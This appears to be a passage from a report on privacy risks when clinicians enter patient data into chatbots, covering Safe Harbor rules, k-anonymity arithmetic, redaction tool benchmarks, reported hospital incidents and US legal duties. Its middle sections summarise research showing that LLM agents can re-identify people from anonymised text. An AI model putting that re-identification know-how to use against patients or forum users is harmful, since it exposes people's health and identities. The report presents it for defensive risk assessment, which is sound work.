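|---|---|---|
| "54-year-old woman" | Allowed | The list covers only ages over 89, and does not include sex |
| Her initials | Not allowed | Parts of a listed identifier count |
| "Admitted in November" | Not allowed | Only the year may stay |
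| The date of a blood test | Not allowed | Test dates count as dates about the patient |
| Her town | Not allowed | It is smaller than a state |
| Her record number | Not allowed | It is on the list |
| Her daughter's name | Not allowed | The list covers relatives |
| Her doctor's name | Usually allowed | The list does not cover staff |
| Her rare disease | Depends | It is not listed, but it could be a unique characteristic |

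A discharge summary is full of dates, so one with only the name deleted would almost certainly still be protected health information, with the legal duties that brings.

The "actual knowledge" condition is harder to apply. HHS gives the examples of a record that lists a patient's occupation as former president of the state university and a multiple birth so unusual that the press reported it. Knowing about research on re-identification does not by itself count as actual knowledge. Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that a clinician who knows the patient and keeps adding details could fail the condition, but nobody has tested this for chatbots. HHS also notes that its guidance does not have the force of law.

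### Counting the people who match

Quasi-identifiers are details that narrow down who someone is without naming them. A record is k-anonymous if at least k people, including the patient, share its quasi-identifiers. If k is 1, those details fit only the patient. Organisations that publish health statistics usually hide small groups. For example, the US agency that runs Medicare does not allow direct reporting of any count from 1 to 10. Privacy researchers often use 5 as their minimum.

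Suppose the woman's hospital serves 400,000 people, and that age, sex, diagnosis and month of admission are independent of one another. The expected number of matches is the population multiplied by the share of people with each detail:

- **Exact age and sex:** 400,000 × 1/80 × 1/2 = 2,500 people
- **A diagnosis that 1 in 500 people have:** 2,500 × 1/500 = 5 people
- **Admission in a known month:** 5 × 1/12 ≈ 0.4 people

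The woman herself matches the description, so the 0.4 is the expected number of other people who do. On these assumptions, there is about a two in three chance that it fits nobody else. Vaguer details make her harder to identify. Writing "in her fifties" instead of "54" raises the expected number of others from 0.4 to about 4, and leaving out the month as well raises it to about 50.

The independence assumption is wrong, and it can make the estimate too high or too low. If the disease is five times as common among women of her age as in the whole population, about 25 people share her age, sex and diagnosis, not 5. If it mainly affects elderly men, there may be nobody else. Some details also overlap. Adding metformin to a prompt that already mentions type 2 diabetes rules out few people, because metformin is a standard drug for it. The 1 in 12 figure also assumes that everyone with the diagnosis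 entered hospital once that year. If only a tenth of them did, the expected number of others falls to 0.04.

The calculation also assumes that the reader knows which hospital is involved. The provider may be able to work this out from the doctor's email address or location. Chats can also reveal something about a user's location after the account details are removed. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a language model inferred users' countries from anonymised chats with a score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, though a country is far less specific than a hospital's catchment area.

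Safe Harbor works much better for demographic details than for clinical ones. Two analyses of the 1990 census, which Weatherhead and colleagues cite, estimated the share of Americans singled out by ZIP code, sex and full date of birth, one at 61% and the other at 87%. HHS puts the share at about 0.04% when the date of birth is reduced to the year and the ZIP code to its first three digits. Safe Harbor has no similar rule for making diagnoses, drugs or operations less specific.

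### How anonymity shrinks over a conversation

Weatherhead and colleagues simulated, without running a chatbot, how k changes as a clinician gives one detail after another. They used 133,262 fictional patients from Synthea, a program that generates artificial health records, because publishing such figures for a real hospital could help an attacker. For each of 5,000 randomly chosen patients, they disclosed up to 11 details in turn, none of them on the Safe Harbor list, and counted how many of the 133,262 records still matched.

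In the main scenario, the details followed the order in which doctors usually present a case: age by decade, sex, race, ethnicity, marital status, main diagnosis, second diagnosis, main medicine, whether the patient had had a procedure, whether they had an allergy, and the year of their first recorded visit. Age alone cut the median k from 133,262 to about 13,700. Ethnicity and the main diagnosis caused the largest later falls, and the median reached single digits by the seventh or eighth detail.

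After the last disclosure, 86.2% of patients were in groups smaller than 11, 79.9% were in groups smaller than 5, and 64.6% were unique. The order of disclosure affected how quickly group size fell below 5, but not these final percentages.

| Order of disclosure | Median number of details before k fell below 5 | Range for the middle half of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics first, then clinical details | 7 | 7 to 8 |
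| Random | 8 | 6 to 9 |
| Rarest detail first | 4 | 3 to 5 |

A single message can contain several details. "A man in his sixties" gives two, and the paper's example conversation discloses eight across six messages. A pasted discharge summary could disclose all 11.

The 79.9% is not an estimate for real patients. Synthea doesn't reproduce all the links between characteristics in real records, and it records ancestry in fine detail, which may explain part of the fall when ethnicity is added. A doctor asking about treatment would often leave out marital status. The result also depends on population size. Among 400,000 similar people, a group of four would become about twelve. But a pasted note may also contain laboratory results, full medication lists and free text, which the simulation left out. For the woman with the uncommon disease, the last row of the table is probably the most relevant,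 because her doctor would probably mention the disease early.

Weatherhead and colleagues discuss, but did not test, three protections: running a model on the hospital's own computers, using a cloud service under a business associate agreement, and adding software that warns the user when few people match the details in the conversation. The first two limit who can read the conversation but do not change how many people match it.

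*PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested protections using real emergency department records. A small model inside the hospital handled each case and could consult a stronger model outside, which sometimes asked for more information. The researchers then counted how many of 205,504 real patients matched what the small model had sent. The table gives the results for the better of two small models.

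| How the small model protected privacy | Median k for one visit | Visits with k of 10 or less | Patients with k of 10 or less after linking their visits | Average accuracy on three clinical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed privacy instructions | 12 | 48% | 92% | 56.4% |
| Rewrote each message | 7,265 | 1% | 8% | 52.6% |
| Had training that penalised identifying details across the whole conversation | 7,916 | 0% | 0% | 59.2% |

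Despite privacy instructions to use age ranges and leave out registration details, the model still revealed a personal detail, such as an employer or next of kin, in 94% of cases. Rewriting also worked badly with the weaker of the two small models, leaving 91% of patients in groups of 10 or fewer once their visits were linked. For an 81-year-old woman who was short of breath, the instructed model wrote a description that matched only two patients, while the trained model called her an older adult, and its description matched 22,799.

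Programs wrote these messages to other programs, and a careful doctor might do better than the instructed model. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that a reminder to "leave out identifying details" is enough, particularly when the same patient comes up in several chats.

### Language models as investigators

Language models also make it easier to identify the person a description fits. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access, and it identified users of the Hacker News forum from their pseudonymous posts with high precision, matching work that would take a human investigator hours. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked 6 of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to specific published work, in some cases identifying the person interviewed.

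Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, ran a larger test in which they knew the correct identities. They had a model write 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit. They then removed the names and asked models to identify the people. The five best setups identified the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Three models did so in 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

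Wen and Li then tested protections on 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. Presidio, a tool that masks names, places and similar items, lowered average accuracy only from 75% to 62%. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of these interviews, because the clues were often in ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a time period.

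These people all had public web pages about themselves, so the results are not estimates for patients. When Wen and Li searched for the people behind 1,250 real anonymised interviews, they could verify only 43 matches (3.4%). Even these interviews were with professionals talking about their work, which tends to leave more public information than a hospital stay does.

*Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about patients. The researchers ran 222,949 notes from a New York hospital through Philter, a widely used redaction tool, and trained a small language model to infer six facts from the remaining text: sex, neighbourhood, area income, insurance type, and the month and year of the note. The model inferred sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. The researchers then searched a database of the whole patient population for people who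 matched the model's guesses and picked one at random. At best, they found the right patient 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.0091% when they guessed the most common value for each fact.

This is a low success rate for an attacker who already has the full patient database. But the attack used an old type of model and matched on only those six facts. An attack that used a newer type of model and also matched on the diagnosis would probably succeed more often, particularly for a patient with a rare disease.

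### Who could make the match

The main objection to this research is that an attacker needs both the chat and an outside source of names. HHS lists three conditions for linking a record to a person: the record must be distinctive, a source with names must exist, and there must be a way to connect the two. Weatherhead and colleagues report no published case of anyone re-identifying a patient from a clinical chatbot conversation.

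For most patients, the risk that a stranger will identify them from a single prompt that omits their name is probably low. A thief with millions of stolen chats would probably start with the ones that contain names, and few people outside healthcare have a patient database to search.

Removing the name gives much weaker protection against people who already know the patient. A neighbour or colleague who sees the chat on the doctor's tablet can, without any dataset, recognise a 54-year-old woman with an uncommon disease who was in hospital in November. HHS gives the example of a researcher who recognises a relative from a complicated series of operations.

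Public information can also identify some patients whose names have been removed. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Washington State hospital discharge data that had no names or addresses. News reports were enough to identify the records of 35 of 81 named patients. A patient with a rare disease might similarly have a fundraising page that could be matched to a chat. A chat that is hard to match today may also become easier to match if the chatbot provider keeps it for years, which is why some experts put a time limit on their de-identification decisions.

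Medical researchers work with de-identified notes. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* describes how the UK protects these notes further by keeping them in secure data environments. A hospital has no such control over a doctor's personal chatbot account, so the patient's privacy depends much more on what the doctor removed.

### What redaction tools catch and miss

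Redaction software can remove identifiers before a note leaves the hospital. Some tools use dictionaries of names and fixed patterns, such as the format of a phone number, while others use trained models. Palacios and colleagues compared several tools on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston, in which human annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers.

| Tool | Identifiers removed | Redactions that matched an identifier |
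|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns alone | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| TiDE, from Stanford | 75.9% | About 80% |
| OpenMed, a trained model | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model | 96.0% | 88.3% |

Even the best of these left about two identifiers per note. TiDE left about 13, but to make the comparison fair, the researchers withheld the list of the patient's real details that it normally receives. It caught every medical record number, but only 48% of phone numbers and 16% of other unique codes. Claude's misses included the hospital's abbreviation and the names of its buildings. Listing these kinds of identifier in the instructions raised Claude's score to about 97.5%, but Claude also removed more clinical text that should have stayed.

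The annotators missed identifiers too. The models redacted 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who checked 49 of them confirmed that all 49 were identifiers. A clinician skimming a note for names would presumably miss more than the trained annotators did.

A tool that finds names in one hospital's notes may miss them in another's. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a trained model found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from another source, while dictionary tools found 97%. A hospital therefore needs to test a tool on its own notes before relying on it.

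High scores for removing identifiers can also be misleading, because they don't show whether patients are protected. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, which tested tools at a UK hospital group, acknowledges that it did not measure the remaining risk of re-identification. A tool with a perfect score could still leave the woman's age, rare disease and treatment in the text. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that redaction errors may also change clinically relevant facts in the note.

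Software that removes names also has to run on a system that is allowed to receive them. Palacios and colleagues used their language models under a business associate agreement (BAA). A doctor who asks a personal chatbot to remove the names from a note discloses them to the chatbot's provider by sending the note.

### Which prompts can become general questions

A doctor can ask a literature question or request a template without mentioning the patient, and the answer will be just as useful. If the template is for a routine referral or a reply to a complaint, the doctor can fill in the details in the hospital's own system.

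A chatbot's second opinion is a little less useful when the doctor removes identifying details. The doctor can give an age range, leave out the hospital and replace calendar dates with "day 1" and "day 4", while keeping the symptoms and test results. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the trained model got the diagnosis right in 38% of cases, compared with 43% for the stronger outside model with the full record. In an unusual case, the detail that identifies the patient may also explain the illness, so the doctor can't always remove it safely.

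A clinician who needs a particular record summarized or translated cannot ask a general question instead. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) classified prompts to an approved tool that searches patient records, and 92.5% were for direct clinical care. In one, the user asked for a summary of the medical history relevant to sleep medicine. The share would probably be lower for a general chatbot, because people use a record-search tool to ask about records.

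The woman's letter is somewhere in between. Her doctor could ask the chatbot for a plain explanation of the disease and each medicine without mentioning a patient, then add a few sentences about her stay by hand. This would protect her much better than deleting her name from the summary, but it would take longer.

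## Reported incidents and what they show

Few healthcare organisations have publicly reported that staff put patient data into an AI tool without approval. Most of the detailed accounts come from the United States in 2026, and the largest involve files covering many patients, not single pasted notes. The organisations often describe the person responsible only as an employee, so some may not have been clinicians.

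### Files containing many patients

In the largest case with a published patient count, an employee at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore uploaded a spreadsheet to a public AI tool that the hospital had not approved. The hospital alerted 3,182 patients, according to Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*. According to a local news report, *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), the spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment between May and September 2026 and may have included names, dates, record and account numbers, departments, medicines and healthcare providers' names. It contained no Social Security numbers or financial account details. The report does not identify the tool or give the employee's purpose.

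The hospital found the upload on 21 September during an internal review, according to the newspaper report *馬里蘭州約翰霍普金斯醫院員工誤用AI工具，導致逾3000名病人個資外洩* (星島日報, 2026). *3182名病患資料傳給AI 刪對話就安全？* (中央社, 2026) dates the upload to the same day, but it is weak evidence for the date because it is a promotional release from Cloudmax, a Taiwanese company that sells Microsoft Copilot licences. The spreadsheet included September admissions, so the hospital probably found the upload within three weeks. It began posting letters to patients on 22 October, a month after the discovery, and offered them 12 months of free credit monitoring.

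The other two bulk cases involved research. Loma Linda University Health (2026), a hospital and university group in California, said in a notice on 27 July that someone had "inadvertently uploaded" a file of patient information to an external AI platform. The upload happened on 25 May, during a study that the organisation's research ethics board had approved. The file may have included record numbers, dates of birth and limited clinical information about orthopaedic care. The notice doesn't name the platform, say whether it was a consumer chatbot, or explain the purpose of the upload. It also doesn't give the number of patients, and The HIPAA Journal's *Data Breaches Announced by Loma Linda University Health & UCLA Health* confirms that the organisation had not disclosed it.

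Weill Cornell Medicine in New York discovered on 6 September 2026 that people it has not named had put radiology patients' information into AI tools for research, without the patients' permission and against its privacy policies. It published a notice on 5 November, which Stempniak (2026) describes in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*. The data included medical record numbers, scan reference numbers, dates and times, diagnoses and treatment plans, but no names, addresses or phone numbers. Weill Cornell suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted. Stempniak reports that it described the tools as "AI tools for processing using machine learning", which could mean a chatbot or a different kind of software for analysing images or data.

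Both research cases fit this subject less closely than the headlines suggest. In each, patient data went to an AI system without proper permission, but neither is clear evidence that a researcher pasted records into a personal ChatGPT account.

### Case summaries, a meeting and a discharge letter

Two psychiatric facilities run by Washington State's Department of Social and Health Services provide a much closer match. An investigation found that an employee of the Lake Burien Transitional Care Facility had several times used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries, which contained patients' names, diagnoses and medicines. These details come from 葉 (2026), *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料*, a Taiwanese news report that relays the HIPAA Journal's coverage and mistakenly places the department in Washington, DC. The state wrote to the families of 12 affected Lake Burien patients. Similar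 use at Western State Hospital affected four more patients. Both facilities told the staff involved to delete everything they had uploaded to ChatGPT and then delete their accounts.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described a similar case in an August 2024 warning about chatbots. An employee of a general practice had entered patients' medical data into an AI chatbot, against the practice's rules. The authority did not name the practice or the chatbot, or say how many patients were involved. It published the case as an example because it had received several reports of employees sharing personal data with chatbots.

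In September 2024, an AI tool disclosed patient data from an online meeting at a hospital in Ontario, Canada, although nobody in the meeting had chosen to use it. The hospital's liver specialists were meeting to discuss patients. A physician who had left the hospital the year before was still on the calendar invitation, through a personal email address, and had recently installed Otter, a consumer transcription tool, on a personal device. The physician did not attend, but Otter joined automatically, recorded the meeting and emailed the invitees a summary with a link to the transcript. According to the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner, the email went to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital, and the transcript covered seven patients.

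The hospital had left a former doctor on the invitation, and nobody stopped an unknown participant from joining. A rule against pasting patient data into chatbots would have prevented neither failure. The commissioner's recommendations included asking Otter to delete the data and making participants wait for admission to online meetings.

The reported case most like the invented discharge letter comes from Australia, where the head of Perth's South Metropolitan Health Service told staff in May 2023 to stop using ChatGPT for medical notes. The service then said that one doctor had used it to write a patient's discharge summary, and that this had not breached confidentiality. It did not publish the prompt, so outsiders cannot check whether the doctor left out only the patient's name or all identifying details.

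Hawaii State Hospital's *Report of Security Breach* (2025) describes an incident involving a staff member's data rather than a patient's. An employee who wanted to reformat some personnel data entered a colleague's name, address, phone number, birth date and Social Security number into the free version of ChatGPT. She then emailed the result, unencrypted, to an IT worker, who asked what she had done. Both reported it to management. The health department barred its employees from using generative AI until they had completed training, and repeated its rule that they may use only approved, paid tools that do not train on the department's data.

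| Organisation | What went in | Tool | People affected | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Bayview | Spreadsheet of admissions and treatment | Unapproved public AI tool | 3,182 patients | Three weeks at most, perhaps the same day |
| Loma Linda | Orthopaedic research file | External AI platform | Not disclosed | Not stated |
| Weill Cornell | Radiology research data | AI tools, not named | Not stated | 11 to 13 weeks |
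| Lake Burien | Case summaries | Personal ChatGPT account | 12 patients | Not stated |
| Western State | Patient information | ChatGPT | 4 patients | Not stated |
| Dutch general practice | Patients' medical data | AI chatbot, not named | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ontario hospital | Recording of a clinical meeting | Otter | 7 patients | As soon as the email was read |
| South Metropolitan, Perth | Discharge summary | ChatGPT | 1 patient | Not stated |
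| Hawaii State Hospital | Personnel details | Free ChatGPT | 1 employee | 5 days at most |

### Scale, research and care

The number of patients in an incident is a poor guide to how much it exposed about each of them. The Bayview spreadsheet affected about 265 times as many people as the Lake Burien summaries, but a case summary from a psychiatric facility probably reveals far more about each person than a spreadsheet row. A row can still effectively disclose a diagnosis if it lists a name beside an HIV drug or an antipsychotic.

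If a clinician uploads a spreadsheet of patients and the original still exists, the hospital can list everyone in it and write to them. If the clinician pasted in a series of notes instead, the hospital has to rely on the clinician's chat history and memory to work out whose data was exposed.

Weill Cornell's research data contained no names but would have failed the Safe Harbor test because it included record numbers and dates. Loma Linda's file may have failed for similar reasons. Only someone with access to a hospital's records can look up its record numbers, but that includes a thief who has stolen the records separately. The researchers may have thought the data was safe without names, but neither organisation says what its researchers believed.

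Time pressure is a weaker explanation for the research uploads than for a doctor's letter at the end of a shift. A study normally runs for months and has a written plan, so the team could in principle wait for an approved tool. Loma Linda's study had also been through an ethics review. But an ethics board reviews what researchers tell it they will do, and a researcher who later decides to try an AI platform may not think of this as a change to the study. Hospitals that give AI training only to doctors and nurses on the wards would miss these research teams.

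### How the organisations found out

The means of discovery is known in three cases. Bayview found its disclosure in an internal review. In Hawaii, the IT worker asked a question after receiving the output. In Ontario, dozens of people learned from Otter's email that it had recorded the meeting. The Hawaii and Ontario discoveries depended on other people receiving the output, and a doctor who pastes a note into a chatbot and reads the answer alone has no reason to send it to anyone.

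Weill Cornell took much longer to discover its entries, which are dated between 10 and 20 June. It found them 78 to 88 days later, by which time the provider might already have deleted the data or trained a model on it. Loma Linda's notice gives no discovery date, but its reference number begins with 260528, which may mean that the organisation opened the case on 28 May, three days after the upload.

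Incidents that don't involve AI can also take a long time to discover, as one at UCLA Health did. The HIPAA Journal reports, in the same article as the Loma Linda case, that UCLA Health wrongly passed patient information to an outside healthcare provider from December 2024 to April 2026 and established this only in July 2026. Hospitals are often slow to notice when authorised people misuse their access, because the access itself looks normal.

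An Australian investigation outside healthcare suggests how much more chatbot use an organisation may find when it looks. In 2024 the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner reported that a child protection worker had used ChatGPT to help draft a report for a court. Odd wording and inaccurate statements had led to the discovery. A review of a year of cases in the worker's unit then found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them. Nearly 900 employees of the worker's department had also visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Signs in a text are not proof, and visiting the site does not mean entering anyone's details, but the practice clearly extended beyond the one case first discovered.

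### Requests to delete

Most of the organisations asked for the data to be deleted, but none of the accounts reports that a provider confirmed the deletion. Bayview told its employee to remove the prompt, the conversation and the file from the tool's history, and asked the company behind the tool to delete the data. According to Cloudmax's release, no public information confirms whether the company complied. Loma Linda and Weill Cornell report only that they asked for deletion.

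The providers may have done everything they were asked. A notice written soon after discovery may be too early to report the result, and hospitals rarely update these notices. But patients need to know whether their data was deleted, and a request doesn't show that it was. Hawaii State Hospital wrote more bluntly that the data "could not be resecured" after the upload.

In the Washington cases, the facilities relied on the staff who had disclosed the data to delete the chats, which is probably unavoidable with personal accounts. The facilities knew that the Lake Burien summaries contained names, diagnoses and medicines, so somebody had evidently found out what was in them. But if nobody saved the chats before the employee deleted them, the state could not later check whether 12 was the right number.

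### What does not reach the public record

A disclosure becomes public only if someone discovers it, recognises it as a breach and reports it to the organisation, and the organisation or a regulator then publishes it. Any of these steps can fail when a doctor pastes a single note into a chatbot. The hospital's systems hold no copy of what was pasted if the doctor used a personal phone, and colleagues see only a well-written letter.

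Publication rules keep many of the remaining cases out of public view. The US health department's public list covers breaches affecting 500 or more people, and of the American patient cases with a known count, only Bayview's is large enough. State rules can have a similar effect. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 42.56.590* (2023), a public agency must notify the state's attorney general of a breach only if it has to notify more than 500 residents. The 16 patients in the two psychiatric facilities are far below that threshold. Hawaii's hospital, by contrast, sent the state legislature a report about one person. The number of published incidents therefore depends partly on local reporting rules.

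Healthcare staff probably disclose patient data to chatbots far more often than health systems report it. Black Book's small survey suggested that about one in ten front-line staff put identifiable patient information into public tools at least sometimes. Even if the true share is only 1%, a health system with 10,000 clinical staff would have 100 people doing this, and most health systems have never reported a case. According to The HIPAA Journal, Netskope, which sells software for monitoring such traffic, has found that PHI is the most common type of sensitive data that healthcare staff upload to unapproved places, including personal cloud apps and AI apps. That finding combines AI with ordinary file storage, so it supports the general point but doesn't give a figure for chatbots.

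The published cases cannot show which hospitals have the worst problem. Bayview may have appeared in the news because its internal review worked. A hospital with no reported incidents may have careful staff, or it may have no way to detect incidents.

The table is an equally unreliable guide to where incidents happen. None of its cases comes from Asia, although the study of physicians' queries in China found that some contained names. European authorities receive many breach reports that they never publish. The Dutch case is known only because the authority chose to mention it, without identifying the practice.

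### Whether any patient came to harm

None of these organisations or regulators reports that a patient lost money, suffered discrimination or received worse care because of the disclosure. Weill Cornell says it has found no evidence that unauthorised people obtained the information and no indication that it was misused.

Such statements are less reassuring than they seem. A hospital can search its own systems, but not the chatbot provider's. A patient whose details were misused would have little reason to connect the misuse with a chatbot. An employer who learned of a psychiatric diagnosis, for example, would be unlikely to say where the information came from. The absence of known harm is therefore some evidence against frequent and obvious harm, such as a wave of fraud after the Bayview upload, but very weak evidence against harm that is harder to detect.

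The Ontario case comes closest to a proven exposure, because Otter's email went to 12 people who no longer worked at the hospital. In the chatbot cases, the data reached a company, but nobody has shown that anyone there read it. Many patients would still consider the disclosure itself a harm, especially those in a psychiatric facility who had confided in staff. Privacy law also generally treats an improper disclosure as a wrong even if no further harm follows.

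The help organisations offer after a breach sometimes does not suit the data exposed. Credit monitoring warns people when someone tries to borrow money in their name. That made sense in Hawaii, where the data included a Social Security number, but the Bayview spreadsheet contained none. Bayview's patients face a greater risk that someone will learn which medicines they take, which credit monitoring does not prevent.

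### What the breach-cost figures measure

Articles on shadow AI in healthcare often quote two costs from IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, $7.42 million and $670,000. Neither is the cost of a clinician entering patient data into a chatbot. For the report, the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations worldwide that had suffered breaches between March 2024 and February 2025.

The $7.42 million is the average for healthcare breaches of all kinds, including hacking and stolen passwords. It covers four types of cost: finding and investigating the breach, notifying people, dealing with the aftermath (legal work and fines, for example), and lost business. IBM studied breaches of roughly 3,000 to 114,000 records, so Bayview's, with 3,182 patients, would barely have qualified, and the Washington, Ontario and Perth cases would have been far too small. Spreading the average over the 16 Washington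 patients gives about $460,000 each, which is implausible when the only reported response was an investigation, some letters and instructions to staff.

The $670,000 is the difference in average breach cost between organisations with a high level of shadow AI and those with little or none. The figure covers every industry and does not isolate the effect of shadow AI. An organisation that does not know which AI tools its staff use may also be slow to install security updates or notice an intruder, and either would make its breaches more expensive. For these reasons, adding the $670,000 to the healthcare average would not show what a breach costs a hospital with a high level of shadow AI, or how much of that cost shadow AI causes.

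IBM also reported that a fifth of the organisations in its study had suffered a breach involving shadow AI. This figure too covers all industries, and the study included only organisations that had already had a breach, so it does not mean that one hospital in five has had such an incident. None of the organisations in the table has published what its own incident cost.

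## What the law and the regulators require

A hospital doctor who pastes a patient's record into a personal chatbot account usually puts the hospital in breach of data protection law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, even if no one misuses the text. The laws differ more in what they require afterwards. To compare them, suppose the doctor in the invented case pasted in the 54-year-old woman's discharge summary on 1 December 2026 and told the hospital's privacy officer at 9 a.m. on Thursday 10 December.

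### Why a treatment purpose is not enough in the United States

HIPAA lets a hospital use protected health information (PHI) for treatment without asking the patient. A doctor can also send a record to a specialist elsewhere without a business associate agreement (BAA), because the specialist is treating the same patient. A chatbot company is not a healthcare provider, so this exception doesn't cover a chatbot that helps with a diagnosis or a discharge letter, though a clinician might reasonably assume it does. Holland & Hart explain that permission to use PHI for treatment doesn't remove the duty to have a BAA with an outside company. Without the BAA, the disclosure is generally impermissible, whatever the doctor intended.

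HHS guidance on cloud companies, last reviewed in January 2023, states that a hospital violates the HIPAA rules if it uses such a company to store or process electronic PHI without a BAA. The guidance does not mention chatbots, but a consumer chatbot stores and processes text on its provider's servers, so the reasoning applies fairly directly. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) also states that customers may not use its services with PHI unless they have a BAA.

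Under the HHS guidance, a cloud company that holds PHI on a hospital's behalf must also follow the HIPAA rules, even if nobody signed a BAA. A company that did not know it held PHI has a defence if it fixes the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known. Once it knows, it must either comply with the rules, return the data securely or, if the customer agrees, destroy it. A hospital with no contract could cite this when it asks a chatbot company to delete a patient's summary. The company could reply that it was serving the doctor, not the hospital, and that its terms excluded PHI, and it is unclear who would win.

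Even with a BAA, some records are not safe to enter into a chatbot. Therapists often keep private notes of counselling sessions apart from the medical record, and they generally need the patient's specific authorisation before sharing those notes with anyone, including a company under a BAA. A separate federal confidentiality rule covers records from addiction treatment programmes and requires extra terms in the BAA. For purposes other than treatment, the hospital must also limit what it discloses to the minimum necessary. Holland & Hart think that pasting an entire record into a chatbot to draft one letter probably exceeds that limit.

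### Whether the hospital has to tell the patient

Under HHS's *Breach Notification Rule*, an impermissible disclosure counts as a breach unless the hospital can demonstrate a low probability that the information has been compromised. To do this, the hospital has to assess at least four factors, which the table applies to the woman's summary.

| Factor | The woman's summary |
|---|---|
| What the information was, and how easily someone could identify the patient | A full clinical history, with her name or with an age, dates and an uncommon disease that could reveal it |
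| Who received it | A company with a privacy policy but no obligations to the hospital |
| Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it | The company's servers acquired it, and the hospital cannot check whether a reviewer read it |
| How far the hospital has reduced the risk | The doctor can delete the chat, but the hospital cannot confirm that the company deleted its copies |

A hospital might be able to show a low probability of compromise if the doctor had used a temporary chat, left out the name and described a common illness in general terms. It would struggle to do so with this summary, mainly because it has no evidence on the third and fourth factors. A hospital can also skip the assessment and notify the patient.

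HHS lists three exceptions to the definition of a breach, and none fits well. One covers a staff member who unintentionally sees a record while acting in good faith and within their authority, but here the information left the hospital. Another covers accidental disclosure between two people in the same organisation who are both authorised to see PHI. The last applies if the hospital believes in good faith that the recipient could not have kept the information, which is hard to argue for a chatbot, since OpenAI may keep even a temporary chat for 30 days. Hospitals also need not notify anyone about data that encryption has made unreadable to the recipient, but this doesn't help much because a chatbot provider's servers decrypt the text to answer it.

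The hospital must write to the woman without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. Under the HIPAA regulations, a breach is discovered when anyone in the workforce other than the person who caused it knows about it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The doctor's knowledge on 1 December therefore doesn't count. The 60 days run from when the privacy officer learned of the breach, so the hospital must send the letter by 8 February 2027 at the latest. The letter must describe what happened, what kinds of information were involved, how the woman can protect herself, and what the hospital is doing about the breach.

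The hospital's other reporting duties depend on how many patients the breach affects. If it affects fewer than 500, the hospital can report to HHS once a year, in this case by 1 March 2027. If it affects 500 or more, the hospital must report to HHS within 60 days, and if more than 500 of those patients live in one state, it must also notify the news media there.

Sixty days is a maximum, although Weill Cornell published its notice exactly 60 days after it discovered the radiology uploads.

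### Which HIPAA changes are in force

The stricter HIPAA security requirements that some blogs present as current law are still only a proposal. In January 2025, HHS published draft changes to the Security Rule, which governs how hospitals protect electronic PHI. Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, report that the government's regulatory agenda now classes the changes as a "long-term action" and has moved the projected final decision from May 2026 to July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that the new date is a planning estimate and that hospitals continue to work under the existing rule.

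The proposal would require, among other things, wider use of encryption, an inventory of the hospital's technology, and written proof every year that each business associate has certain safeguards in place. It would do more to secure approved chatbots than personal accounts, because a hospital can't list an account it doesn't know about or require proof from a company it has no contract with.

Separately, HHS has finalised changes to the Privacy Rule, which may be adding to the confusion. It published them on 19 November 2026 and they take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. HHS says the changes are meant to make it easier for patients to get their own information and for providers to coordinate care.

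### State laws on clinicians' use of AI

The United States has no national requirement to tell patients about every use of AI in their care, according to *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's newsletter article that also compares the state laws. California requires a notice on certain messages to patients written by generative AI, but exempts any that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. The doctor in the invented case read the letter and corrected a line, so under California law the woman would probably receive no notice.

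In Texas she probably would. AGG's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* describes a duty, in force since 1 January 2026, to tell patients clearly, when care is first provided, that AI is being used in their diagnosis or treatment. There are limited exceptions for emergencies. The wording that Ashoo quotes covers any AI system used "in relation to health care service or treatment", which seems broad enough to include a letter explaining the woman's medicines.

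A second Texas law, *S.B. No. 1188*, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review any records the AI creates. It also requires health records under a provider's control to stay physically in the United States, including records held by cloud companies. OpenAI stores content from personal accounts in the US and elsewhere, so a doctor who pasted a record into one could arguably break this rule too. The hospital could respond that text in a doctor's personal account is no longer a record under its control, but that would mean admitting it had lost control of patient information.

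This Texas law is unusual in that it applies directly to doctors, because its definition of a covered entity includes individual practitioners. The state's attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation in a year, $25,000 for each knowing violation, and $250,000 if the practitioner knowingly used PHI for financial gain. After three violations, a licensing body can suspend or revoke the practitioner's licence.

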